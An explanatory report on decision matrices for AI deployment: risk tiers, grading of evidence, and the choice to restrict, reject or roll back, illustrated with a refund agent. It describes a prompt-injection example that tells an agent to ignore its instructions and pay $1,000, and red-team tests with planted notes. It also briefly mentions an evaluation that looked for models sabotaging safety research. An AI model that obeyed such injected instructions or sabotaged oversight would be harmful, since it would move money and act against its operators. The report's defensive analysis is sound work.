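# Decision matrices for deploying AI systems: risk tiers, strength of evidence, and when to restrict, ask for evidence, reject or roll back

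## What a deployment decision matrix is

A deployment decision matrix is a rule for deciding whether, and how far, an organisation may use an AI system. It takes two inputs, the harm the system could do and the quality of the evidence about it, and returns an action, such as deploying the system or asking for more tests. Not every organisation that follows such a rule writes it out as a table.

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent, a language model that can operate software tools, to handle customer refunds. The agent could read each complaint and recommend a refund to a clerk, who then pays or declines. It could also make the payment itself, either after a clerk approves it or alone, up to a cap. The model may be the same in all three versions, but they differ in how well they prevent a mistake from losing money. A clerk who spots a bad recommendation loses half a minute, while a bad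 payment that the agent makes alone goes out before anyone checks it.

In *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, Srivastava (2026) applied a set of rules to these same versions, using synthetic data, and reached a different decision for each. The recommender could start a live pilot and later qualified for expansion. The agent that pays after approval failed the risk test at the scope proposed for expansion, so Srivastava advised a redesign. The agent that pays alone could run only in shadow mode, where staff record what it would have done and no money moves.

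An organisation approves or refuses a configured system, which is the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting of use. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) points out that a model with good benchmark scores may still be deployed with a tool that moves money, a source of untrusted text, and an approval step that reviewers treat as a formality. The organisation's approval holds only for a stated scope, which sets what the system may do, for whom, how often, with how much human approval and for how long.

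Volume alone can change the deployment decision for the same model. In another synthetic scenario from Srivastava's pilot paper, one action in a hundred is an unsafe attempt, each one that gets through costs $200, and the company will tolerate $300,000 of such losses a year. At 300 cases a day, the expected annual loss is 300 × 365 × 0.01 × $200, or $219,000, which is within the limit even without a safeguard. At 1,644 cases a day, it is about $1.2 million. Reviewers who can check 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the unsafe attempts they see would stop only about 31% of all unsafe attempts at that volume, leaving a loss of $827,820, still far above the limit.

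### Inputs and actions

The harm input is a risk tier of low, medium or high. The tier applies to a system at a stated scope. Almost any grading would place the refund recommender lower than the agent that pays refunds on its own.

The evidence input is a grade for a particular safety claim, such as "no refund above the cap leaves the account". The claim is supported if the evidence establishes it for all the conditions in question, and partly supported if the evidence establishes it for only some of them, such as complaints in English when half the customers write in Spanish. It is unresolved if the tests are too few, too poor or in conflict, and contradicted if a test has shown a violation. A shop that has never tested its cap (unresolved) is in a different position from one that has seen the cap fail (contradicted), though people tend to confuse the two grades.

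The full matrix assigns an action to every pairing of tier and grade. Deploying means letting the system run at the scope its owners asked for. Reducing scope means allowing a more limited deployment, such as one with a lower cap, fewer customers or a clerk's approval restored. Requesting evidence means leaving the decision open and specifying what would settle it. *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?* (2026), a proposed standard for judging additions to industrial AI systems, makes a similar response the default when evidence is insufficient, conflicting or imprecise. Reducing scope and requesting evidence often go together, since a narrow deployment is one way to collect the missing data.

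Rejecting a system means refusing it at that scope before it goes live. Only a system already running can be rolled back, which means returning it to an earlier version or a narrower scope, or withdrawing it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) includes both outcomes for changes that an agent proposes to itself. A change that fails evaluation never goes live. One that passes enters a canary release, a trial on a limited part of live operation, and is removed if the trial goes badly. After either failure, the old version stays in service.

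Other schemes divide the possible decisions differently. Srivastava's *R-BED* uses deploy, restrict, escalate, remediate and stop. Escalation differs from the other four because it changes who decides and leaves the system's permissions unchanged.

### How it differs from a risk grid

A deployment matrix is easy to confuse with a table that risk managers have long used, which has likelihood on one side and severity on the other. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, contains a well-developed version. Severity runs from negligible (for money, a loss under $100,000) to catastrophic (a death, or a loss of $10 million or more). Probability runs from frequent down to eliminated. Each combination has a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. A batch of wrong refunds costing the shop $50,000 would have negligible severity, so the risk would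 be medium if such batches were frequent and low if they were occasional.

A grid like this ranks risks, sometimes wrongly, but doesn't show how strong the evidence for each likelihood is. The standard favors measured rates but allows verbal descriptions, such as "unlikely, but possible to occur", where none exist. Suppose one shop rates over-cap payments as remote after 50,000 logged refunds, and another gives them the same rating because its engineers are confident in the prompt. Both shops' risks land in the same cell, but a deployment matrix would separate them. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, has a table that does this. Where errors would be serious, a system with no record on that type of task is labeled "AI-restricted", while one with a mature record on well-defined, easily checked work gets a fair degree of autonomy.

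After a risk is assigned a level, someone still has to decide what to do about it. Under the military standard, a designated authority must accept the risk, as a separate and documented step, before anyone exposes people or equipment to it. For high and serious risks, a representative of the users must also agree.

The same standard's treatment of software is much closer to a deployment matrix, because it uses potential harm and missing evidence to determine a choice of actions. The Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out historical data as a basis for it. For software, it therefore uses a second table, which combines severity with the degree of control the software has, up to full autonomy, to set how much analysis and testing the programme must do. The standard warns that this table, despite resembling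 the first, is "not an assessment of risk". If the team leaves that work unfinished for the most critical software, it must record the gap as a high risk. The programme manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting the high risk.

### Inherent risk, residual risk and the two errors

Safeguards can reduce the harm a system does, so most schemes estimate harm twice, once without safeguards and once with them. Inherent risk is the harm the system could do without safeguards. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* illustrates malicious input with a message telling an agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender. If the refund agent's payment tool accepts any amount, the inherent risk includes that $1,000 multiplied by the number of times the trick works.

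Residual risk is what remains once safeguards that have been shown to work are in place. If the shop adds a payment server that refuses anything over the cap, whatever the model requests, the residual risk includes refunds below the cap to people who are owed nothing, and the chance that the server check itself fails. In *R-BED*, Srivastava gives no credit for a clerk clicking "approve" on a long queue until someone has planted bad refunds in the queue at a realistic workload and measured how many the clerk stops. He also wants residual risk written down as an upper bound or as unknown, never left out as if it were zero.

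The shop can still get the decision wrong in two ways. A false release means deploying a system that the shop should have held back. For example, the shop lets the agent pay refunds without approval, and fraudsters find a wording that the testers never tried. A false restriction means holding back a system that the shop should have deployed. If the shop only lets a sound agent recommend refunds, customers wait days for money they are owed, and clerks keep making their own mistakes. Both errors depend on how the system would behave in use, which nobody can observe when making the decision, so even a careful reviewer will sometimes make each one. False releases are easier to notice afterwards because the losses appear in the accounts, while the refunds that a restricted agent would have paid correctly aren't recorded anywhere.

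### Test result, assessment, decision

*R-BED* keeps three separate records. The test result holds the counts and their statistical uncertainty. The evidence assessment holds the grade of each claim and the reasons for it. The decision holds what the system may do, on whose authority and until when. Srivastava shows how these records can differ using his own example of a refund agent, in which all the numbers are synthetic.

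In his example, testers try to force 25 over-limit refunds through a sandbox, a test environment cut off from real money. The test result is that none completes. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate still reaches 13.7%, above the 10% ceiling that the rules had set beforehand for a small pilot only. Nobody had tested how quickly staff would notice a failure, either. The assessment is therefore "unresolved", and the decision is to keep the agent in the sandbox.

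Engineers then add an independent authorisation check on the server. A reviewer from outside the team forces 60 more attempts, and again none completes. The upper end of the interval is now 6%, so the claim counts as supported for that build and that pilot. That support depends on the server check, because the model is no harder to fool than before. Planted notes led it to request an over-limit refund in 3 of 20 early trials, and the attack still produces the request after the fix.

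The decision is still not to deploy, because the rules absolutely prohibit completing an unauthorised refund, and no evidence from production-like conditions supports the separate claim that this never happens. Srivastava allows a 30-day pilot on 5% of tickets, with human approval retained, but notes that a general release would need a ceiling far lower than 10%. He also says that nobody has validated the method empirically, so the example shows that the rules give definite answers but not whether those answers are better.

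*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for machine-readable deployment certificates, makes a similar division between evidence, which establishes what is known, and a formal mechanism that uses that knowledge to permit or prohibit deployment. This division is useful because two businesses can agree on what a test shows and still decide differently, since one can absorb losses that would ruin the other. A manager under deadline pressure may also have grounds for going ahead on an unresolved claim. If evidence and decisions are recorded separately, she has to enter this as an exception in her own name and cannot just relabel the claim "supported".

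### Origins and present use

Deployment decision matrices come partly from military system safety, which now covers AI directly. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on defence procurement, programmes must assess hazards from AI and autonomy in the same safety process as other hazards.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft from the American drug regulator, proposes that drug companies establish the credibility of an AI model for a particular "context of use", a concept close to scope. Covington's *10 Practical Takeaways From FDA's Biopharma AI Guidance* (2025) explains that the central question is whether the evidence is sufficient given the model risk, which combines the model's influence (how much its output counts beside other information) with the consequence of the decision.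 BioSpace's *FDA’s New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement* reports the agency's example of a model that alone determines which trial participants go home and which stay in hospital for monitoring. Influence is high because nothing else informs the decision, and consequence is high because a patient wrongly sent home could have a life-threatening reaction there. The draft is not binding and covers only AI that produces information for regulatory decisions about drugs.

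Banks first faced this problem with the statistical models they use for lending and financial risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other bank regulators, generally calls for validating a model before its first use. When an urgent business need requires using a model before it is validated, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely, which amounts to reducing scope while the evidence is incomplete. The term "inherent risk" needs some care, because in this guidance it refers to a model's complexity, assumptions and data quality. The guidance is non-binding and excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank with a refund agent would have to extend the principles on its own.

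Companies that build agents get looser advice. In its guide for developers, OpenAI tells them to rate the risk of every tool as low, medium or high, based on factors such as reversibility and financial impact, and to have a person oversee large refunds until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. This advice uses both inputs of the matrix, risk and strength of evidence, but the guide does not define how much confidence is enough. The companion page, *Safety in building agents*, recommends leaving approvals switched on and lists an agent offering a refund it shouldn't as an example of what can go wrong.

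For developers of the most capable models, the decision covers releasing models as well as products. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes protocols for deciding whether, how and under what conditions to release a system. If the risk remains unacceptable after mitigation, the developer adds further safeguards, halts the deployment or recalls the model. Written protocols can be incomplete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one developer's framework that uses explicit matrices, with actions such as restricting access to authorised users or delaying release until the risks are mitigated. The review scored its go/no-go protocol at 50% because the framework does not fully explain the basis for a decision or who makes it.

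## Assigning a risk tier

To set a risk tier, an assessor needs four facts: how bad a failure could be, whether anyone can undo it, how many people or transactions it could reach, and how much the system does before a person steps in.

Reversibility needs its own question because even a modest loss can be permanent. In *R-BED*, Srivastava treats a consequence as high if it is severe or irreversible, and sorts an agent's actions into four groups: those with no outside effect, those that reverse automatically, those that take effort or compensation to reverse, and those nobody can reverse. A refund recommendation has no outside effect until a clerk acts on it. A payment to a fraudster takes effort to recover, and the shop may never get the money back.

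Reach matters because software repeats its mistakes. A clerk who misreads one complaint pays one refund in error, but if a certain wording gets the agent to issue a refund in error, it may keep working until someone notices.

### Severity and control in the military standard

*MIL-STD-882E* combines two of these facts, severity and autonomy, in its software criticality matrix. Engineers first give each software function a control category:

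- An autonomous function controls hazardous equipment and leaves no chance for a planned, safe intervention.
- A semi-autonomous function leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act.
- A redundant fault-tolerant function issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with independent backups for every defined hazard.
- An influential function informs an operator's decisions, but no accident follows if the operator does nothing.
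- A function with no safety impact neither controls anything hazardous nor supplies safety information.

They then look up a criticality index, where 1 demands the most work.

| Degree of software control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
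| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An autonomous function that could kill someone has index 1. The programme must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. If the same function only informed an operator, it would have index 3, and the programme could leave out the analysis of design and code. A semi-autonomous function that could cause a loss of between $1 million and $10 million has index 2, and the programme can leave out only the code analysis. If the worst outcome is negligible, every function with a safety role needs only safety-specific testing, however autonomous it is.

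The autonomous and semi-autonomous rows differ only under "critical", so a chance to intervene does not lower the rating when a failure could be catastrophic. These values come from the 2012 text, but GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the 27 September 2023 revision as the current edition.

Assigning an index is useful only if the programme then does the work that the index requires. In a conference talk, *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment*, the defence consultant Whitford (2015) says that programmes often stop analysing once they have assigned the index. They tag some requirements as safety-related and test those. In his view, this produces at best the evidence required for index 3, even for functions with index 1 or 2.

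### Placing the refund agent

The military matrix covers hazardous equipment, so it applies to a refund agent only by analogy. Srivastava's synthetic scenario can supply the amounts, since it has expected annual losses of $219,000 at 300 cases a day and about $1.2 million at 1,644. If the shop counts a year of bad refunds as one series of events, the smaller loss falls in the matrix's "marginal" category and the larger one in "critical".

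The agent that only recommends refunds is influential, and its index is 4 at either volume. The agent that pays alone is autonomous, with an index of 3 at the lower volume and 1 at the higher. The agent that pays after approval resembles redundant fault tolerance because a clerk has to complete each payment, but that category also requires independent backups for every hazard, which one clerk doesn't provide. Semi-autonomous is the safer reading, with an index of 3 at the lower volume and 2 at the higher.

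Suppose the shop turns these indices into tiers with an invented rule, in which 4 is low, 3 is medium, and 1 or 2 is high. The matrix leaves out whether a payment can be recovered, so the shop also raises the tier one step when a payment is hard to recover and nobody can stop it beforehand.

| Scope | 300 cases a day | 1,644 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends refunds | Low | Low |
| Pays after approval | Medium | High |
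| Pays alone | High | High |

Another reason the middle row changes with volume is practical. At the higher volume, the reviewers in that scenario can check little more than a third of the cases.

The recommender's low tier depends on clerks making the decisions themselves. If they accept every recommendation without reading the complaint, the agent effectively controls the payments. A July 2026 draft for testing laboratories, on the website of the California Water Boards, the state's water regulators, allows human review to lower a tool's score only if the review is independent, technically competent, documented where required, and capable of detecting the relevant failure. It requires the reviewer to check the underlying evidence, not just whether the answer looks reasonable.

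### Why the tier should rest on inherent risk

Suppose the shop wants the agent to make payments without human approval and has just added a server-side check to enforce the spending cap, but nobody has tested the check. If the team counts it when setting the tier, the tier falls from high to medium, and the team has to do less testing, including of the check itself.

CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model for British public services, shows what testing the team would avoid by assigning a lower tier. It has four tiers, from R1 (low) to R4 (critical). An R3 system needs comprehensive red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack the system to find its weaknesses. An R2 system needs only "red-team lite", which might miss the wording that gets past the check.

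Srivastava prevents this by setting the class by inherent consequence and never lowering it because a control exists. A strong control reduces the residual risk instead. *MIL-STD-882E*, which covers hazards in general, has a similar baseline called initial risk. It stays fixed, and engineers record later estimates beside it.

The military software matrix is less strict. An independent safety mechanism can move a function from autonomous to semi-autonomous, which in the critical column lowers the index from 1 to 2 and removes the requirement for code analysis. But the standard also classes any item that mitigates a catastrophic or critical hazard as safety-critical. The shop could likewise test the agent less if it tests the server check more.

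One argument for letting safeguards lower a system's tier is that companies would have a reason to develop cheaper or more effective safeguards, because these would make deployment easier. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, describes mitigations that move a system into a lower tier. Under one approach it discusses, a company has a risk budget and chooses whichever safeguards bring the system within it.

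Their approach assumes that someone has already measured how much each safeguard reduces the risk. They also warn that an extremely capable system may remain unacceptable if attackers can remove or bypass its safeguards. Neither they nor Srivastava would lower the tier for an untested safeguard, so they disagree only about proven ones. One drawback of a fixed tier is that a shop with a thoroughly tested cap must still meet high-tier requirements. But if the matrix also grades evidence, a successful test of the cap already improves that grade, so lowering the tier as well would count the test twice.

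### Legal classes and capability thresholds

The EU AI Act mostly classifies systems by their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It places heavy duties on high-risk systems, which include safety components in regulated products and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. A chatbot's operator mainly has to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and most other uses carry few specific duties. The high-risk duties have not started yet, because amendments moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026.

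The developers of the most capable models assign risk levels by what a model can do. They test whether it can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and they require stronger protections if a result is above a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works this way. In September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to cross the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

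Caputo and colleagues explain that developers prefer capability tests because the tests are fairly simple to run and don't require uncertain estimates of how likely and how severe a harm would be. But a test can miss a dangerous capability, because a model may be strong at one dangerous task and weak at a neighbouring one. A test also shows only the least a model can do, since a better prompt or tool may improve its performance. And the harm depends on who uses the model and what defences they face, which a capability score doesn't measure. Caputo and colleagues recommend that bodies such as government AI security institutes supply this information, because an AI company is poorly placed to survey malicious groups.

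Neither system distinguishes a refund agent that recommends refunds from one that issues them on its own. The EU Act doesn't because refunds are not on its high-risk list, and a developer's capability threshold doesn't because both versions may use the same model. US bank regulators' 2026 guidance leaves out AI agents. For most ordinary business agents, the organisation that deploys them therefore has to set its own risk tiers.

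### Merged risks and reversed rankings

Many organisations set those tiers with a grid that combines two rough scores. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) collects 24 problems with such grids, building on a 2008 article by the risk analyst Anthony Cox. Most of these problems come from using ordinal scales, whose levels have an order but no fixed distance between them, so "high" is worse than "medium" by an unspecified amount.

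A grid can give very unequal risks the same rating. *MIL-STD-882E* classifies every loss of $10 million or more as catastrophic, so it doesn't distinguish a $10 million loss from an equally likely $10 billion loss.

A grid can also rank risks in the wrong order. In an example that Krisper takes from Cox, one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under an older edition of the military standard, both would arguably count as frequent. The one-ounce spill is negligible each time and is rated medium, while the ten-pound spill is rated high. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the weekly ten-pound spill.

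Multiplying the scores can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper imagines a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week and a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On his scales, the car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, which gives 6, while the plane scores 4 and 1, which gives 4. But the plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car only 26. Krisper puts the car's total at about 100 litres, which understates the reversal.

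According to Krisper, Cox proved that a grid with ordinal scales can never be fully consistent with the real risks, and set out weaker conditions that some grids can meet. Only one three-by-three grid with evenly divided axes meets them. It rates a cell low if either input is at its lowest, high if both are at their highest, and medium otherwise. Cox also found that a grid can do worse than random choice when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Refund losses may well follow that pattern, with many small mistakes and an occasional large fraud.

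The California draft shows how this affects AI tiers. A laboratory scores severity from 1 to 5, scores reliance on the AI's output from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two. The result sets the minimum level of vetting:

- 1 or 2: basic guidance and a named user.
- 3 to 5: tests of representative output and mandatory human review.
- 6 to 9: a formal risk assessment and tests designed to make the tool fail.
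- 10 to 16: approval by quality assurance staff and independent verification.
- 17 to 25: full validation, or a ban if adequate control isn't feasible.

A tool that formats text automatically scores 5, because its errors have negligible severity (1) and reliance on it is at the highest level (5). A tool that occasionally advises on a matter where a mistake could lead to the release of invalid data also scores 5, with severity at 5 and reliance at 1, so it gets the same vetting.

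The draft's example of an AI that writes a procedure for expert review scores 3 × 2 = 6, one tier above the critical advice. This ranking depends on the numbers assigned to the levels. Krisper lists 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 as another way to number five levels in the same order. With those numbers, the critical advice ranks higher, scoring 16 × 1 = 16 against 4 × 2 = 8 for the procedure.

### Vetoes, decision tables and estimates of loss

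The California draft partly corrects this with escalation rules, which apply even when low reliance gives a tool a low score. A tool that interprets raw analytical data or calculates reportable results belongs in at least the fourth of the five tiers. One that can release results without a person, or override a failed quality check, goes in the top tier or is prohibited. In the draft's seven worked examples, the product alone already gives the stated tier, so the rules matter for cases that the examples don't include.

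A decision table avoids multiplication. Srivastava uses one to decide how closely to monitor a system. It has six rules, and the first one that matches sets the level of monitoring. A system whose consequences are in the top two of four classes gets the closest monitoring if its controls are unproven, its evidence is stale or unresolved, or harm might occur before anyone detects it. A system with severe or irreversible consequences can move down one level if its controls are verified, its evidence is current and detection is fast, but no further. Narrow exposure can't compensate for a severe consequence, whereas it could if the two scores were multiplied. Someone still has to decide which consequences are severe, and Srivastava describes his tables as illustrative defaults.

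Krisper would replace grids with direct estimates of loss, using a range for each input and a simulation of the possible totals. This suits the refund agent because its losses are measured in money and its mistakes show up within weeks. An expected annual loss compared with the company's limit is more informative than "medium". The method suits other harms less well. Caputo and colleagues also prefer numbers, but say that the error bars for some AI risks are unacceptably large and that damage to fundamental rights seems inherently qualitative. For those risks, they recommend tiers based on written scenarios. Krisper concedes that numerical methods can also omit an important factor, and that it may take years to learn whether an estimate was right.

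In a deployment matrix, ranking risks in the wrong order is a worse problem than merging them. A tier has to determine how much evidence to demand, so two unequal risks can share a tier if both deserve the same scrutiny. A reversed ranking gives the wrong system the closest scrutiny. The shop can set the tier with a decision table and, where the harm can be measured in money, check it against an estimate of losses.

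### Inconsistent tiers

Different assessors can get different results from the same rule, even a sound one. CDDO describes British departments' approaches to AI assurance as inconsistent, with some teams adding too many controls and others too few, but gives no figures. Measuring this inconsistency properly would mean giving several assessors the same descriptions of AI systems and counting how often their tiers matched.

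The California Water Boards file contains several rival schemes for the same laboratories. The multiplication scheme allows AI to calculate reportable results, with approval from quality assurance staff and independent verification. Another scheme, which sets the tier by how close a task is to the reported data, prohibits AI for calculations on raw instrument data. A third is based on whether the tool has access to client data and whether it affects data quality, and it lists finding the root causes of problems under both medium and high risk.

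A fourth scheme adds up the scores from five questions. Each answer scores at least 1 and the lowest tier covers totals of up to 5, so a task qualifies for that tier only if it gets the lowest score on every question. The scheme's example, manually integrating instrument data, has a high failure impact and totals 11, which puts it in the top tier. If the laboratory could easily deploy a backup, the total would drop to 10 and the task would move to the middle tier, even though a failure would have the same impact.

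These are working drafts, so they are weak evidence about how people apply a finished scheme. Some of the disagreement comes from counting different harms. The scheme based on closeness to reported data puts drafting performance appraisals at low risk, because a mistake there can't corrupt a test result. The EU AI Act lists AI that evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, since workers can lose their jobs over a wrong evaluation.

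### How teams lower a tier

Teams also have reasons to prefer a low tier. Under CDDO's model, when a supplier changes the underlying AI model, the team behind an R2 service reruns its regression and bias tests, while an R3 team has to pause its service and validate it again. CDDO's model also makes the service or product owner accountable for the tier, and that person usually wants the service to launch. Technology and safety specialists classify the service with advice from lawyers, which limits the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

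Vague boundaries make it easy to argue for a lower tier. Krisper describes the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, where one level of exposure means a few times a year for most drivers and the next means once a month or more for an average driver. Something that happens six times a year could be assigned to either level. For a borderline product, a slightly lower score can reduce the safety level from D to C and halve the development effort. Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers, so that a system just below a boundary goes into the higher tier. They recommend larger buffers where measurements are less certain and where the potential harm is greater.

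Changing a label can have the same effect as changing a score. In the California scheme, a tool with major severity that acts with little or no review scores 4 × 5 = 20 and lands in the top tier. If its owner calls it "decision support" and says that qualified staff give final approval, it scores 16 and drops a tier, even if the staff approve everything. A U.S. Air Force supplement for one test complex openly relabels both the medium and the low risks of *MIL-STD-882E* as low, so an improbable accident that could kill someone is a medium risk in the standard and a low one at the complex. The standard permits tailored tables with formal approval, but someone who sees only the word "low" can't tell which table it came from.

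Splitting a system is harder to spot because every part can have an accurate score. At 1,644 cases a day, the agent that pays after approval is in the shop's high tier. Suppose the shop registers it as six agents, one for each product line, with 274 cases a day each. Each agent's expected loss before safeguards is about $200,000 a year, which makes its severity marginal and its tier medium. The total expected loss is still $1.2 million a year.

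ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide a function into parts with lower safety levels, but the parts must be independent, redundant and diverse, so that one fault can't disable them all. The six refund agents share a model, a prompt and a payment tool, so a message that fools one will probably fool the others. The shop should therefore give them a single tier, based on their combined volume.

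## Grading the strength of the evidence

The risk tier sets how much evidence to demand, and the evidence grade records how far that evidence settles each safety claim.

Every claim starts as unresolved because nobody has tested it yet. Adequate tests can change its status to supported or partly supported, and a verified violation changes it to contradicted. Repairing the fault creates a new configuration, so the claim about the repaired system is unresolved until someone retests it. Srivastava likewise treats every improvement as a new claim that needs its own evidence.

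Other schemes use different grades. Srivastava has no "partly supported" grade. He narrows the claim until the evidence covers it, so tests on English complaints would fully support a claim limited to English complaints. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026), a position paper by Microsoft practitioners, allows partial support and separates evidence that fails to support a claim from evidence that is indeterminate. Both count as unresolved in this report because neither settles the claim.

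### Clean trials and failure rates

Suppose testers force *n* over-cap refunds and none goes through. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of a completely clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high failure rate makes a clean run unlikely, so the testers can rule out any rate that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − *c*, where *c* is the confidence level, here 0.95. Solving for *p* gives the upper bound:

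*p* = 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*)

For 29 clean trials, this is 1 − 0.05^(1/29), or about 9.8%. Srivastava gives the number of clean trials needed for three tolerated rates:

| Tolerated failure rate | Clean trials at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. If no trials fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. A plan that allows one failure needs more trials, 46 instead of 29 for a 10% rate.

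These counts use a one-sided bound, while the intervals in Srivastava's refund example are two-sided. After 25 clean trials, the one-sided bound is 11.3% and the two-sided interval reaches 13.7%. Both exceed his 10% ceiling, but after 30 clean trials a team would pass with the one-sided bound and fail with the two-sided interval, so it should choose the method before testing.

The 95% means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a run this long with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound.

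### Setting the tolerated rate first

The shop should set the tolerated rate according to how much harm it can accept. In the earlier synthetic scenario, 300 cases a day produce 1,095 unsafe attempts a year. If the shop can accept one completed over-cap refund a year (an invented limit), the tolerated rate is 1 in 1,095 unsafe attempts, and the shop needs 3,279 clean trials.

Srivastava's 10% ceiling suits a much smaller exposure, a pilot that takes 5% of tickets for 30 days. At 300 cases a day, that is 450 tickets, with four or five unsafe attempts. Even if 10% of those attempts got through, the average would be less than one over the whole pilot.

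If the team picks the acceptable failure rate after seeing the results, it can always find one that the system meets. After 25 clean trials, for example, it could call 12% acceptable. Repeating a test until it passes has a similar effect. A system that fails 10% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 29 trials in a row, but a team that runs ten such batches has a 38% chance of seeing at least one clean batch. Adding trials until the result looks good also invalidates the bound, unless the team uses a sequential test designed for that purpose.

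The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Sixty rewordings of one trick are closer to one trial than to sixty. Palia and colleagues point out that the failure rate in an adversarial test depends on the attacker's knowledge, strategy and budget, so the result describes the attacks that the testers tried. Fraudsters adapt, and one who spends a month on the agent may find an attack that the testers missed.

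Repeating a test adds little when the safeguard is ordinary code, which gives the same answer to the same request. The shop would learn more about the server check on refunds by reading the code and testing unusual requests, such as a large refund split into several small ones or an amount in another currency.

### No failures and one severe failure

A verified failure carries more weight than a clean run. Ten thousand clean trials lower the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.03%, but they cannot establish that a refund above the cap never goes through. One verified refund above the cap disproves that claim. Palia and colleagues give the more serious example of a model that provides usable help with building a chemical weapon on one occasion. That single case may justify restricting access, even if nobody knows how often it would happen.

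A single failure matters less for a claim about a rate. If one of 60 forced refunds had completed, it would contradict the claim that no such refund ever completes. But the one-sided upper bound on the completion rate would be about 7.7%, still below the 10% ceiling, so the evidence would still support the rate claim.

A failure found by attackers also doesn't show how common failures are in ordinary use. The testers in Srivastava's example wrote their planted notes to fool the agent, so the 3 successes in 20 don't measure the share of real complaints that would fool it.

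Testers also need to verify a failure before counting it, and until they do, the claim being tested should stay unresolved. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for models that sabotage safety research and used a language model to grade the transcripts. The grader flagged some as sabotage, but people reviewed a subset of those and found only false alarms.

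### What the test measures and who runs it

A large test can still measure the wrong thing. Palia and colleagues describe a customer-support test that rewards an agent for completing a refund but doesn't check who controls the account, whether company policy allows the refund, or what the ledger shows afterwards. The agent's statement that it paid a refund, its request to the payment tool, the tool's reply and the change in the ledger are separate pieces of evidence. Even the ledger doesn't show whether the payment was authorised. Checking that requires comparing the payment with the customer's identity and the shop's rules.

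Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, tested the value of checking an agent's result itself. Their system uses language models to list a task's requirements, run checks on the finished work and keep the evidence. If only the record of the agent's actions supports the final result, the system reports it as unverified. A check that crashes or can't be run never counts in the agent's favour.

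One evaluation tested whether a system could pick a passing attempt from five recorded attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. On the 36 tasks where some attempts had passed and others had failed, it chose correctly 30 times. The system's language model chose correctly 24 times when it scored only the transcripts. A transcript scorer built on another model chose correctly about 28 times, so part of the system's advantage may depend on the model.

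The tested configuration also has to match the one the shop will deploy. A model's resistance to planted instructions in a laboratory doesn't establish that it will resist them with the shop's prompt, customer records and payment tool. Conversely, the shop's access controls may make a failure seen in the laboratory harmless. Palia and colleagues therefore ask for an explicit argument for why a result still applies despite each difference. A shop needs the same kind of argument to extend evidence from a narrow scope to a wider one.

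People who built the system may, without any dishonesty, test only the failures they already thought of. Srivastava records who produced each piece of evidence on a four-level scale:

- I0: the team that builds or operates the system.
- I1: a separate team that reports to the same management.
- I2: an independent function in the organisation with its own reporting line.
- I3: an outside party with no commercial interest in the outcome.

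Srivastava doesn't accept I0 evidence alone when a possible consequence is severe or irreversible. An independent tester can still run a bad test, so the independence level qualifies the evidence but doesn't determine its grade. It is plausible that independent testers find failures that self-assessment misses, but Srivastava lists this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested for his method.

### When evidence expires

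Evidence applies to the configuration that produced it. Srivastava has teams record the model version, prompt, tools, permissions and other components behind each result, and how strongly the result depends on each. When a component changes, a table determines what happens to the evidence:

| Dependence on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
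| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

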